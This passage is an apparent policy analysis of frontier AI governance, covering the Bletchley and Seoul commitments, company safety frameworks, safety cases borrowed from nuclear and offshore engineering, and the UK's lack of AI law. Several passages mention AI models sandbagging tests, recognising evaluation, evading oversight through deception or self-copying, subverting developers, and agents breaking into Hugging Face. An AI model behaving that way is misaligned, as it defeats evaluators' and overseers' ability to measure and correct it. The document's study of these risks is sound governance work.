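At the summit, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which set out a shared view of the risks of frontier AI and committed them to build a common scientific understanding of it. Governments also agreed to develop their own capacity to evaluate models, each according to its circumstances, and companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute. The minister's report to Parliament lists no agreement on thresholds, which companies and governments took up in Seoul the following May.

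The testing agreement allowed the new institute to examine models, but the minister mentioned no consequence for a model that did badly. When a UK Parliament committee asked Donelan about an AI bill for that session, she confirmed that no law would soon create such a consequence.

### The five-question test

The answers below are for the scaling chapter as the government published it in October 2023, except where the table mentions another chapter.

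| Question | *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* |
|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Risk, which the developer links to a model's dangerous capabilities |
| 2. What follows | Safeguards chosen in advance and preparations for a pause, all optional |
| 3. Who sets the line and who judges | The developer does both, consults and informs the government, and lets outsiders verify |
| 4. Safety argument | Not in the scaling chapter, but one appears in the chapter on sharing information |
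| 5. Closeness to a source | Same structure as Anthropic's policy and some shared terms; thanks to ARC but no citation of a company's framework |

The UK government's 2023 guidance describes something close to a safety case without using the term. Its chapter on sharing information suggests that, before training certain frontier models, a developer should give the authorities an overall safety assessment justifying why the training run is low-risk enough to go ahead. The supporting material could include evidence from smaller models, the developer's risk assessments and its testing plans. Like a safety case, the assessment supports a claim about a particular activity with evidence, but the government did not ask developers to break the claim into parts or answer objections. Anthropic's first scaling policy contains a similar idea, an "affirmative case" that a model will not undermine safety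 measures or cause a catastrophe, but only in its sketch of level 4.

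## What did governments agree about thresholds at Seoul in 2024?

South Korea and the UK hosted the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to the Bletchley summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leading developers promised at the summit to set thresholds for severe risk and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said they also planned to identify thresholds, but did not say what should happen when a model reached one.

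### What the companies promised

The two host governments announced the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the summit. Sixteen companies had signed. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists their names and gives the full wording in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025.

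Each company committed to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It would also monitor how close its models were to the thresholds.

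Signatory companies could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, so capability thresholds in the strict sense were optional. A company could measure the risk left after safeguards, as the UK's 2023 guidance did, or a model's underlying abilities, as Anthropic did.

The companies made a firmer commitment to stopping than the UK's guidance, which had advised developers to prepare for a pause. At Seoul they promised to continue with a model only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They made no exception for what competitors might do. Anthropic's 2026 policy, under which a delay depends partly on rivals' progress, is hard to reconcile with that promise. However, the signatories reserved the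 right to change their approach as the science developed if they explained why in public, which Anthropic did.

Governments had a modest role. Each company would take advice on its thresholds from trusted outsiders, including the government of the country where it is headquartered, "as appropriate". It would also share with them, again as appropriate, details too sensitive to publish. The company itself would judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. Signatories also agreed to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their risks, "if at all", so a company could meet this commitment by stating that no outsiders take part.

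The UK Government's website files *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) under "Guidance". The label is a little misleading, because the Commitments are promises by companies rather than advice. A government cannot make promises on a company's behalf, so the hosts had the companies make them in their own names.

### What the ministers planned

The UK, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada all signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement on 22 May. Its full text is in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China attended the session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The day before, the five countries had also signed the shorter Seoul Declaration, in which leaders "note" the companies' Commitments but do not endorse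 any particular threshold.

The ministers accepted a role in identifying the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They gave two examples of capabilities that could pose such risks. A model might meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers left out cyberattacks and automated AI research, though both are common in company frameworks.

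Ministers' commitment to act was weaker than their analysis. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics on thresholds and dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, went further, stating that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". The plan to collaborate can be read that way, but ministers did not write that the thresholds would be the same in every country, or promise to adopt or publish them.

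| Question | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Risk above a threshold, which a company may define by capability | None yet, though ministers named two kinds of dangerous capability |
| 2. What follows | Safeguards, or in the extreme no development or deployment | Nothing specified |
| 3. Who sets the line and who judges | The company does both, with government advice where appropriate | Governments would propose thresholds with others; no judge named |
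| 4. Safety argument | None, though companies must explain their thresholds | None |
| 5. Closeness to a source | Same structure as the UK's 2023 guidance and the first company frameworks | Similar wording to the Commitments on severe risks and mitigation |

In May 2024 all five governments signed the statement, which covers dangerous capabilities and thresholds. If one of them later published a document without thresholds, it is unlikely to have done so because it was unaware of the idea. The statement is also a possible common source for any wording the five governments later shared.

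### Companies from the five countries

South Korea had two signatories, Naver and Samsung Electronics, and Canada had one, Cohere. Japan and Singapore had none, even after more companies signed in 2025, so their governments had no domestic signatory to advise on thresholds. The UK's case is less clear because its government listed Google together with Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company.

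Samsung's response was the furthest from the American template. Its *AI Safety Framework* covers AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung red-teams its models and tests them on public benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness. If it finds a weakness, its developers may retrain the model or choose a safer one. Samsung has no threshold for severe risk and no rule for stopping. Its *AI Ethics* page presents the framework as meeting the "Seoul AI Business Pledge", which is apparently separate from the Commitments. The Korea Times (2024) reported a pledge made at a forum during the summit and described it as aligned with the Commitments.

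#### Naver

Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine, published its *AI Safety Framework* (2024) less than a month after the summit. The two dangers it covers are "loss of control", meaning that AI severely disempowers humanity, and misuse, such as making biochemical weapons.

To guard against loss of control, Naver aims to assess its frontier systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. The amount of computation used in training can serve as a proxy for performance. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had said it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic used a multiple of four. Nothing about the danger makes six the obvious choice, so the match suggests that Naver took its timetable from Google DeepMind. But Naver did not adopt the capability thresholds that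 the timetable was meant to serve, and it does not say what test result would count as dangerous or what it would then do.

Naver handles misuse with a grid:

| | Low need for safety guardrails | High need for safety guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose system | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special-purpose system | Open to authorised users only | Do not deploy |

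Naver's grid contains an if-then commitment, since Naver would not release a general chatbot that needed guardrails until they worked. But Naver starts from a system's purpose, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI start from what a model can do. The grid also covers only release, so METR credits Naver with a condition for halting deployment but none for halting development.

The copy on Naver's website is dated June 2024 but mentions an AI Safety Center that the company founded in March 2026, so Naver has edited at least part of it since publication. The testing intervals are original, because Naver gave the same ones when it announced the first version.

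In July 2026 Naver published *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), in which it calls the earlier document a "Beta" and moves the focus from models to services. Naver explains that it now combines its own and other companies' models in products such as search and shopping, and that the same model can pose different risks in different products. It also cites South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect that January. In its new grid, Naver gives the closest attention to services in areas where the Act recognises "high-impact AI", a category based on use.

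The new framework has no loss-of-control category and no timetable tied to performance, and its strictest box no longer reads "do not deploy". For a high-risk service, Naver now promises an impact assessment before launch and safety evaluations afterwards. It will decide whether a service meets its safety standards, but it does not commit to withholding one that fails. Naver does not say whether the 2024 text still applies. Moving towards a use-based approach makes sense for a company that mostly runs consumer services, because bias or fraud in those services will affect many more people than rogue models, which are so far hypothetical. But a Naver model with dangerous knowledge of biology would now get special attention only once someone built it into a service.

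In this case, the state influenced the company. Naver started with an idea developed by American and British companies and ended up using a category from a South Korean statute.

#### Cohere

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, considered capability thresholds and rejected them. In its February 2025 framework, it describes how other developers set thresholds for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or self-replication, and says it will concentrate on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" (Cohere, 2025). In a chart of examples, Cohere rates discrimination by a tool that summarises job applications as both likely and severe. It rates malware as very harmful but unlikely among its customers, because employers control how staff use their systems.

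Part of Cohere's argument is that research on AI and biological weapons has covered access to information but not the other steps an attacker must complete, and has not systematically compared language models with tools such as the internet. Those were fair criticisms of several early studies. They are a weaker reason for having no threshold, because people who doubt a danger can also make an if-then commitment, as Karnofsky argued. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons also includes a comparison with older tools.

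Under what Cohere calls its "bright line", it considers a model safe to launch if tests show no significant regression from the previous version, and its chief scientist has the final say. This standard is relative, so a new model that was no more biased or easier to attack than the last one, but much better at planning the release of a pathogen, would pass unless Cohere's tests covered that planning ability. Cohere makes no general promise to stop development, and METR credits it with neither condition for halting.

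When Cohere announced the framework, it said the document was part of its commitments from the Seoul summit. Cohere can point out that signatories were free to define thresholds in several ways. But signatories had also promised frameworks that focused on severe risks and gave specific examples of intolerable situations, and Cohere's gives no such examples. Nobody had the power to decide whether the framework met the commitments.

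### The institutes' network

At Seoul, the leaders of the ten countries and the EU also agreed, in a statement of intent on safety science, to build an international network. AI safety institutes and similar offices launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The founding members were the five countries studied here (Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK), Australia, the European Commission, France, Kenya and the United States.

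In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described itself as a forum for technical experts and set four priorities. Members would share research, develop common testing practices (including joint exercises), work towards shared ways of interpreting test results, and help countries at every level of development to take part. The priorities do not include thresholds. Shared interpretation of test results comes closest, but two institutes can agree that a model answered 70% of a set of virology questions correctly and still disagree about whether that is dangerous.

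The declaration issued at the French summit in February 2025 only noted the earlier voluntary commitments and still set no thresholds. The UK and the United States declined to sign it.

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It kept the same ten members, and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. British officials described the change as a refocusing on the science of evaluation. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) emphasised the omission in its headline, but testing had been central to the network's work since its founding, so its purpose changed less than the headline might suggest.

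The network completed its first best-practice document in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice to independent evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. In a companion piece, France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change the next step. That result is a threshold, and the institutes left it to whoever commissions the test to set it.

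The network proposed no shared thresholds when it launched, when it changed its name or when it announced this guidance. Governments may have exchanged proposals in private. That would have met the ministers' stated goal, because they had only hoped to have something "for consideration" before the French summit.

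## Where did safety-case language come from, and who uses it now?

Capability thresholds and if-then commitments came to governments from companies and the researchers who advised them. Safety cases mostly went from government to AI companies. British regulators had been asking operators of dangerous plants for safety cases for decades before anyone proposed writing one for a language model.

### Reactors and oil platforms

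The safety case first appeared formally in the UK nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. A company needs a licence to run a reactor in Britain, and the licence conditions now require it to produce and assess its own safety cases. Inspectors question these cases and can refuse permission for a major step such as restarting a reactor.

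The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, on 6 July 1988 and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. He objected that many safety rules imposed solutions instead of setting objectives, lagged behind the technology and encouraged operators to put compliance ahead of safety. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case. Regulations made in 1992 required this and barred operators from running an installation until the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case.

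Lawyers call rules of this kind goal-based. Such a rule might require that people on board can survive a fire until they can escape, whereas a prescriptive rule might specify the thickness of a fire wall. The operator works out what the goal requires on its own platform and argues that it has done enough. This approach suits industries in which operators know their technology better than the state does and designs change faster than rulebooks, as is the case in frontier AI. But it also depends on a regulator with the expertise to find flaws in the argument and the power to reject it.

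### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers generally use the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the operator begins the safety case when development starts and keeps it up to date until the system is decommissioned.

Many writers set out the argument in a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which gives two main ways to get from a broad claim to one that evidence can support. A developer can split the claim into parts (decomposition), for instance by replacing "the model creates no cyber risk" with one claim for each kind of attack. It can also swap the claim for one about something similar that it can measure (substitution), for instance by replacing "the model is bad at finding software flaws" with "the model failed this test of finding software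 flaws".

Every step needs an assumption. The decomposition works only if the list of attacks is complete, and the substitution only if the test resembles real work. The developer writes each assumption as a "side-claim" next to the step that depends on it, and is supposed to defend it too. The developer also records "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

### Can the model help a novice attacker?

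The simplest kind of AI safety case is an inability argument, which holds that the model could not cause the harm even without any safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed one for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, a joint paper by GovAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They believed developers were already relying on such arguments for the models of the time, often without spelling them out.

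Each claim in this table is supported by the claim or evidence beneath it.

| Claim | Support | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk | Separate claims about familiar and novel kinds of attack | Somebody has settled what risk is acceptable |
| The model creates no unacceptable risk through familiar kinds of attack | One claim for each scenario, starting with the easiest | The scenarios cover what matters |
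| The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical infrastructure | Results on exercises in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | The exercises and pass marks predict success in real attacks |
| The model stays below the apprentice's score on the exercises | Test scores | The test conditions match how attackers would use the model |
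| The scores show the model's full ability | Records of the testing and independent review of them | Testers have thought of every reason a score might be too low |

Novel attacks need different treatment because developers cannot test for methods nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues ask the developer to monitor for such attacks after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and be able to take the model offline quickly. They note that harm could occur before monitoring detects the attack, and that a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

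For familiar attacks, the developer describes scenarios made up of an attacker, a method and a target. It can concentrate on the easiest scenarios, since a model that is no use to a beginner with a simple task probably cannot carry out a harder attack either. This shortcut is sensible, but it could miss a model that teaches a novice nothing yet lets an experienced criminal launch ten times as many attacks. Goemans and colleagues list the scale and frequency of attacks among the questions for later research.

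Testers cannot let a novice attack a real power grid, so they use "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. These are easy to grade because the player either finds the string or does not. To set the pass mark, testers need to know how well people of different skill levels do with only internet search.

Suppose one set contains 40 exercises, using invented numbers. Apprentices solve 12 on average and non-experts solve 4. Non-experts solve 6 with the model's help, and the model solves 7 when it works mostly by itself while a tester watches. The developer would run this second test because an attacker could build the model into an automated agent. Both results are well below 12, so the claim about this set holds. If the model had solved 13, the developer would need a different argument, most likely that its safeguards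 would prevent the harm.

The argument depends as much on the 12 as on the 7. Volunteers lack a real attacker's motivation, which can distort the comparison in either direction. If the apprentices don't try hard, the pass mark is too low and the test is stricter than the developer intended. If the novices using the model don't try hard, the model looks less helpful than it is.

The score of 7 could also be too low if the testers missed useful prompts or tools. Goemans and colleagues want the testers to keep improving both, and to train the model further on solved examples, until more work brings little improvement. Outsiders would then review the records. A hostile state might still have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on, which the testers could not match. The developer can allow for this by setting the pass mark lower than it thinks necessary.

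The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. That judgement is now dated. By September 2026, OpenAI was recommending that developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, according to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

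Each scenario in the template has a capability threshold, which in the example is the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues took the idea of a threshold from the companies and put it inside an older form of argument from British engineering, so a developer must defend the threshold as well as the test result.

### What the UK institute published

The AI Security Institute first explained its plans in *Safety cases at AISI*. It intended to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, focusing on autonomy and loss of human control. For existing models, it considered arguments based on capability tests sufficient for these risks, because those models could not cause an irreversible loss of control.

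The cyber template followed in late 2024. In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, the AI Security Institute wrote that developers could use it for some current systems and that the general approach could also work for much more capable ones. The institute's *Safety Cases* page lists four more pieces from the first half of 2025: a sketch of a case based on controlling a model that might misbehave (January), a general explanation (February), a sketch based on having AI systems debate each other (May), and an example for safeguards against misuse (June).

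Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, described safety cases to companies as a way to put the plans in their safety frameworks into action. The pitch was modest and probably shrewd, because companies could keep their frameworks and use safety cases to supply the reasoning the frameworks lacked.

Goemans and colleagues say they were influenced in structuring their templates by earlier ones that the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield and others wrote, mainly for self-driving vehicles. Those earlier templates belong to the same tradition as the nuclear and offshore safety cases. This is clearly policy transfer by Wolman's standard, which is that the borrowers knew about the original, although here they were researchers, not legislators.

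All of this is research, which has less authority than official guidance. The term does not appear in the UK's 2023 guidance or in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which the government published as guidance.

The two statements that South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Canada signed at Seoul also contain no request for a structured safety argument. Goemans and colleagues called safety cases consistent with the companies' Seoul commitments, but a company could meet those commitments without writing a safety case. The testing advice that the network of institutes completed in 2026 would help with the bottom two rows of the table above. The network's members have worked on the evidence together but have not agreed on what a developer should use it to prove.

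### How developers took up the idea

AI companies and the institute were working on safety cases in the same months, and both borrowed from older industries. Besides requiring an affirmative case from its own staff, Anthropic sketched parts of a safety case in 2024 for a hypothetical future model. In that scenario, the developers can no longer rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe or deliberately fail their tests. They therefore cannot rely on the model's inability to cause harm and have to find another argument. Anthropic has since reached a similar point with biology.

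OpenAI went further in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, the company said that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI said the documentation would ideally rise to the level of a safety case, which it called an "aspirational north star", but it did not call for mandatory safety cases, as some accounts suggest. It doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

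*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI uses safety cases to review training runs. The training team argues that a run is safe based on how the team trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another staff member then writes a dissenting report that identifies weaknesses in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on the case.

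OpenAI no longer makes an inability argument, which would claim that its models could not do serious harm if they tried, so its case has to rest on their training and the barriers around them. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines also leave out deployment, so they do not cover the decision that Goemans and colleagues designed their template for.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced, and said these processes were slowing its releases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz said he did not know whether the September plan would be enough, but that fully implementing it would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of where things stood.

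### Objections to the method

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to run, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence of danger. The Royal Air Force's Nimrod is an example. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. Its compilers had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the document as paperwork.

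AI developers face similar temptations. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure could pick the exercises that a model does badly on. They propose writing down the defeaters and having outsiders approve the choice of tasks. OpenAI's dissenting report is a good response to the same problem because it makes finding fault somebody's job. But the dissenter and the executives with the veto all work for the company that wants to train the model.

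Another objection is that the science is too immature to support the argument. An engineer who writes a safety case for an oil platform knows how steel behaves in a fire, but nobody understands language models that well. Goemans and colleagues concede that the completeness of any safety analysis is perhaps the core challenge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also sketches a case that rests on inability, and warns that such a case may be neither sufficient nor sound, even for near-term systems.

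The uncertainty grows as an argument gets longer. The template treats each claim as true once the developer has supported it. But if a case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in future versions, which would at least show readers how much less confident they should be in the whole case than in each claim.

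Their reply to the whole objection is that developers are making these arguments anyway. A company that releases a model because it did badly on a hacking test has assumed that the test was realistic, the testers tried hard enough and the pass mark was in the right place. Writing these assumptions down lets critics attack them one at a time. This is a persuasive reason to write safety cases but a poor reason to trust them, and a long, well-organised document could give outsiders more confidence than the evidence justifies.

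The hardest objection to answer is that no regulator judges an AI developer's safety case. Goemans and colleagues assume that someone outside the safety case has already decided how much risk is acceptable after weighing the model's benefits. In the nuclear and offshore industries, regulators have published views on tolerable risk and can reject an operator's case. An AI developer sets its own standard, writes the argument and then accepts it. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees them, but both are part of OpenAI.

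Supporters can point to some early outside scrutiny. OpenAI promises in its guidelines to give auditors enough access to check a safety case. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four independent assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), whose work it described as complementing its safety cases. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable.

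In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they had less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September, when he pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The assessors can publish criticism, but OpenAI does not have to stop a training run in response. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims and the power to stop among the gaps in regulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. It might agree on what a good safety case contains, but its founders would be three of the companies that have to write safety cases.

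## Why has the UK not put its own guidance into law?

As of December 2026, no British law requires an AI developer to set a threshold, test a model before release or hold it back if the tests go badly, though the government recommended all three in 2023. The AI Security Institute cannot make a company hand over a model, and no regulator can block one. At first ministers did not legislate because they thought existing regulators could cope and wanted to leave room for innovation. By 2026 they also argued that a British law could do little about models built abroad.

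### Rules for sectors

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its approach to AI in a white paper (a formal statement of policy) in March 2023, seven months before it published its guidance on frontier models. It proposed no AI statute and no AI regulator. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, would apply five principles in their own fields:

- safety, security and robustness
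- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Ministers wanted flexibility, agility and innovation, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. The article also asked whether some problems would fall outside every regulator's remit, and frontier models did. A financial regulator can deal with a bank's lending software, but a model still in training belongs to no sector, so no existing regulator was in a position to enforce the 2023 guidance on thresholds.

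The government kept this approach in its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation. It accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, but wanted to understand the risks better first. In May the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that regulating by sector was right and told the next government to be ready to legislate. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee had also found a weakness in the voluntary system, because some developers had not given the new institute their models to test before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley. The MPs wanted the government to identify any that had refused.

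### The bill that never came

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That month's King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, repeated the aim in softer terms. A bill limited to those companies would have been the obvious place to put thresholds into law, but the government never introduced one. Ministers came to favour a broader bill, but did not introduce that either. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that Parliament meanwhile spent months arguing about AI and copyright during the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which did not regulate AI as such.

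The government's priorities had also changed. Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, put economic growth first and expected AI to provide some of it. In February 2025 his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This moved its remit closer to the companies' frameworks, which mostly cover the same dangers, and further from the white paper, which had made fairness one of its principles. The institute gained no legal powers. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as highly effective but still reliant on the companies' goodwill in November 2026.

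Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026 and within a week had scattered responsibility for technology policy across government (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). He abolished the technology department, and in September ministers admitted that parts of it had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). But he gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table.

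### Losing and regaining access to American models

In September 2026 the institute lost early access to new American models. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British tested them. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The first time, it withheld the latest version of its Mythos model without giving the institute a reason, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit.

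The Trump administration reversed its request within weeks. The Telegraph first reported the change on 11 October, according to the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, who had lobbied for the reversal, confirmed the next day that the institute would again test models before release. When Bloomberg asked him how long this would last, he said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

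A legal right of access might not have prevented the gap, because a company caught between a British statute and a request from its own government could have launched later in Britain. But under such a law, refusing access would have had consequences for the company, and in September it had none. The episode also gave British ministers a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, where President Trump rejects guardrails on AI. No public evidence shows that this has delayed a bill, though it probably played some part.

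A lack of money or expertise does not explain why the UK has not put its guidance into law. The Associated Press reports in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that the British institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. The UK is in the opposite position to the EU candidate countries Stone describes, which passed laws their officials could not carry out.

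### The speech of 12 October

Narayan (2026) confirmed the restored access in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London. He began with the children who worked in Britain's early factories. Parliament's laws did little to protect them until the state appointed inspectors in 1833. He concluded that governments must build expert institutions as well as pass laws. The example is awkward for a minister without a bill, because the factory inspectors had an Act of Parliament to enforce and the institute's experts do not.

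Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) sets out the measures. The firmest is to extend the use of frontier AI to find security flaws in government systems, after two pilots helped find and fix more than a thousand. Officials would also explore whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before Parliament, could better protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human control. They would look at how organisations might report near misses, and work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents. Support for AI verification, which means checking claims about how developers have built and tested their systems, would follow in the coming months.

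Narayan also told the companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This is phrased as an if-then commitment, but it has no threshold, test or penalty, and it is vaguer than the government's 2023 advice. None of the measures in the Cabinet Office's announcement places a duty on developers. The government says it will work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". Under the Bill, those operators are mainly the organisations that run essential services.

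Four days before the speech, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported why Narayan did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told a reporter that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is not the same as a ban on training. The argument is also weak because copyright depends on who owns the training data, so the law could catch a harmless model trained on pirated novels and miss a dangerous one trained on licensed textbooks. Nor does it stop anyone in Britain from using a model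 trained abroad.

### Amending the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the only government legislation under discussion that might soon include rules on frontier AI. It would tighten security requirements for services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require all these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would therefore regulate the organisations that an AI agent might attack, and Parliament would have to amend it to cover the agent's developer.

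In September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tried to amend the law to let the government order an emergency shutdown of a malfunctioning model. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that the government rejected the amendment on 11 September, arguing that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. That is true, and a reasonable argument against expecting much from a national switch, but it does not address a model doing damage through services in Britain, where cutting access might help.

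Ministers have so far promised one amendment of their own to the Bill. A cyberattack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions in late November, and Burnham said AI tools had apparently enabled it. The government then promised an amendment that would commit it to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services, but would place no duty on developers.

### What Parliament's committees want

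On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. It found that British laws mostly apply once a system is in use, which leaves responsibility with the users of AI instead of its designers. The bill would sort systems by risk and impose heavier duties on the riskier ones. It would also ban some practices, including subliminal manipulation and, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the development of very powerful systems such as superintelligence. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that one regulator could know enough about every sector, from healthcare to legal services. They wrote that the government was expected to reply by 14 November.

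The committee's chair, Labour MP Alex Sobel, has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that could cause serious damage to the UK's security, and would let the government restrict "precursors" to one. The bill comes closer to a capability threshold than anything ministers have proposed. But bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one has no government support.

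The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out a more detailed plan on 18 November. It identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards and asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. SCL, which covers technology law, summarises the committee's proposed remedies.

| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions of harms and risk thresholds | Ministers decide which risks are acceptable |
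| 2. Access to models | Developers give independent evaluators meaningful access |
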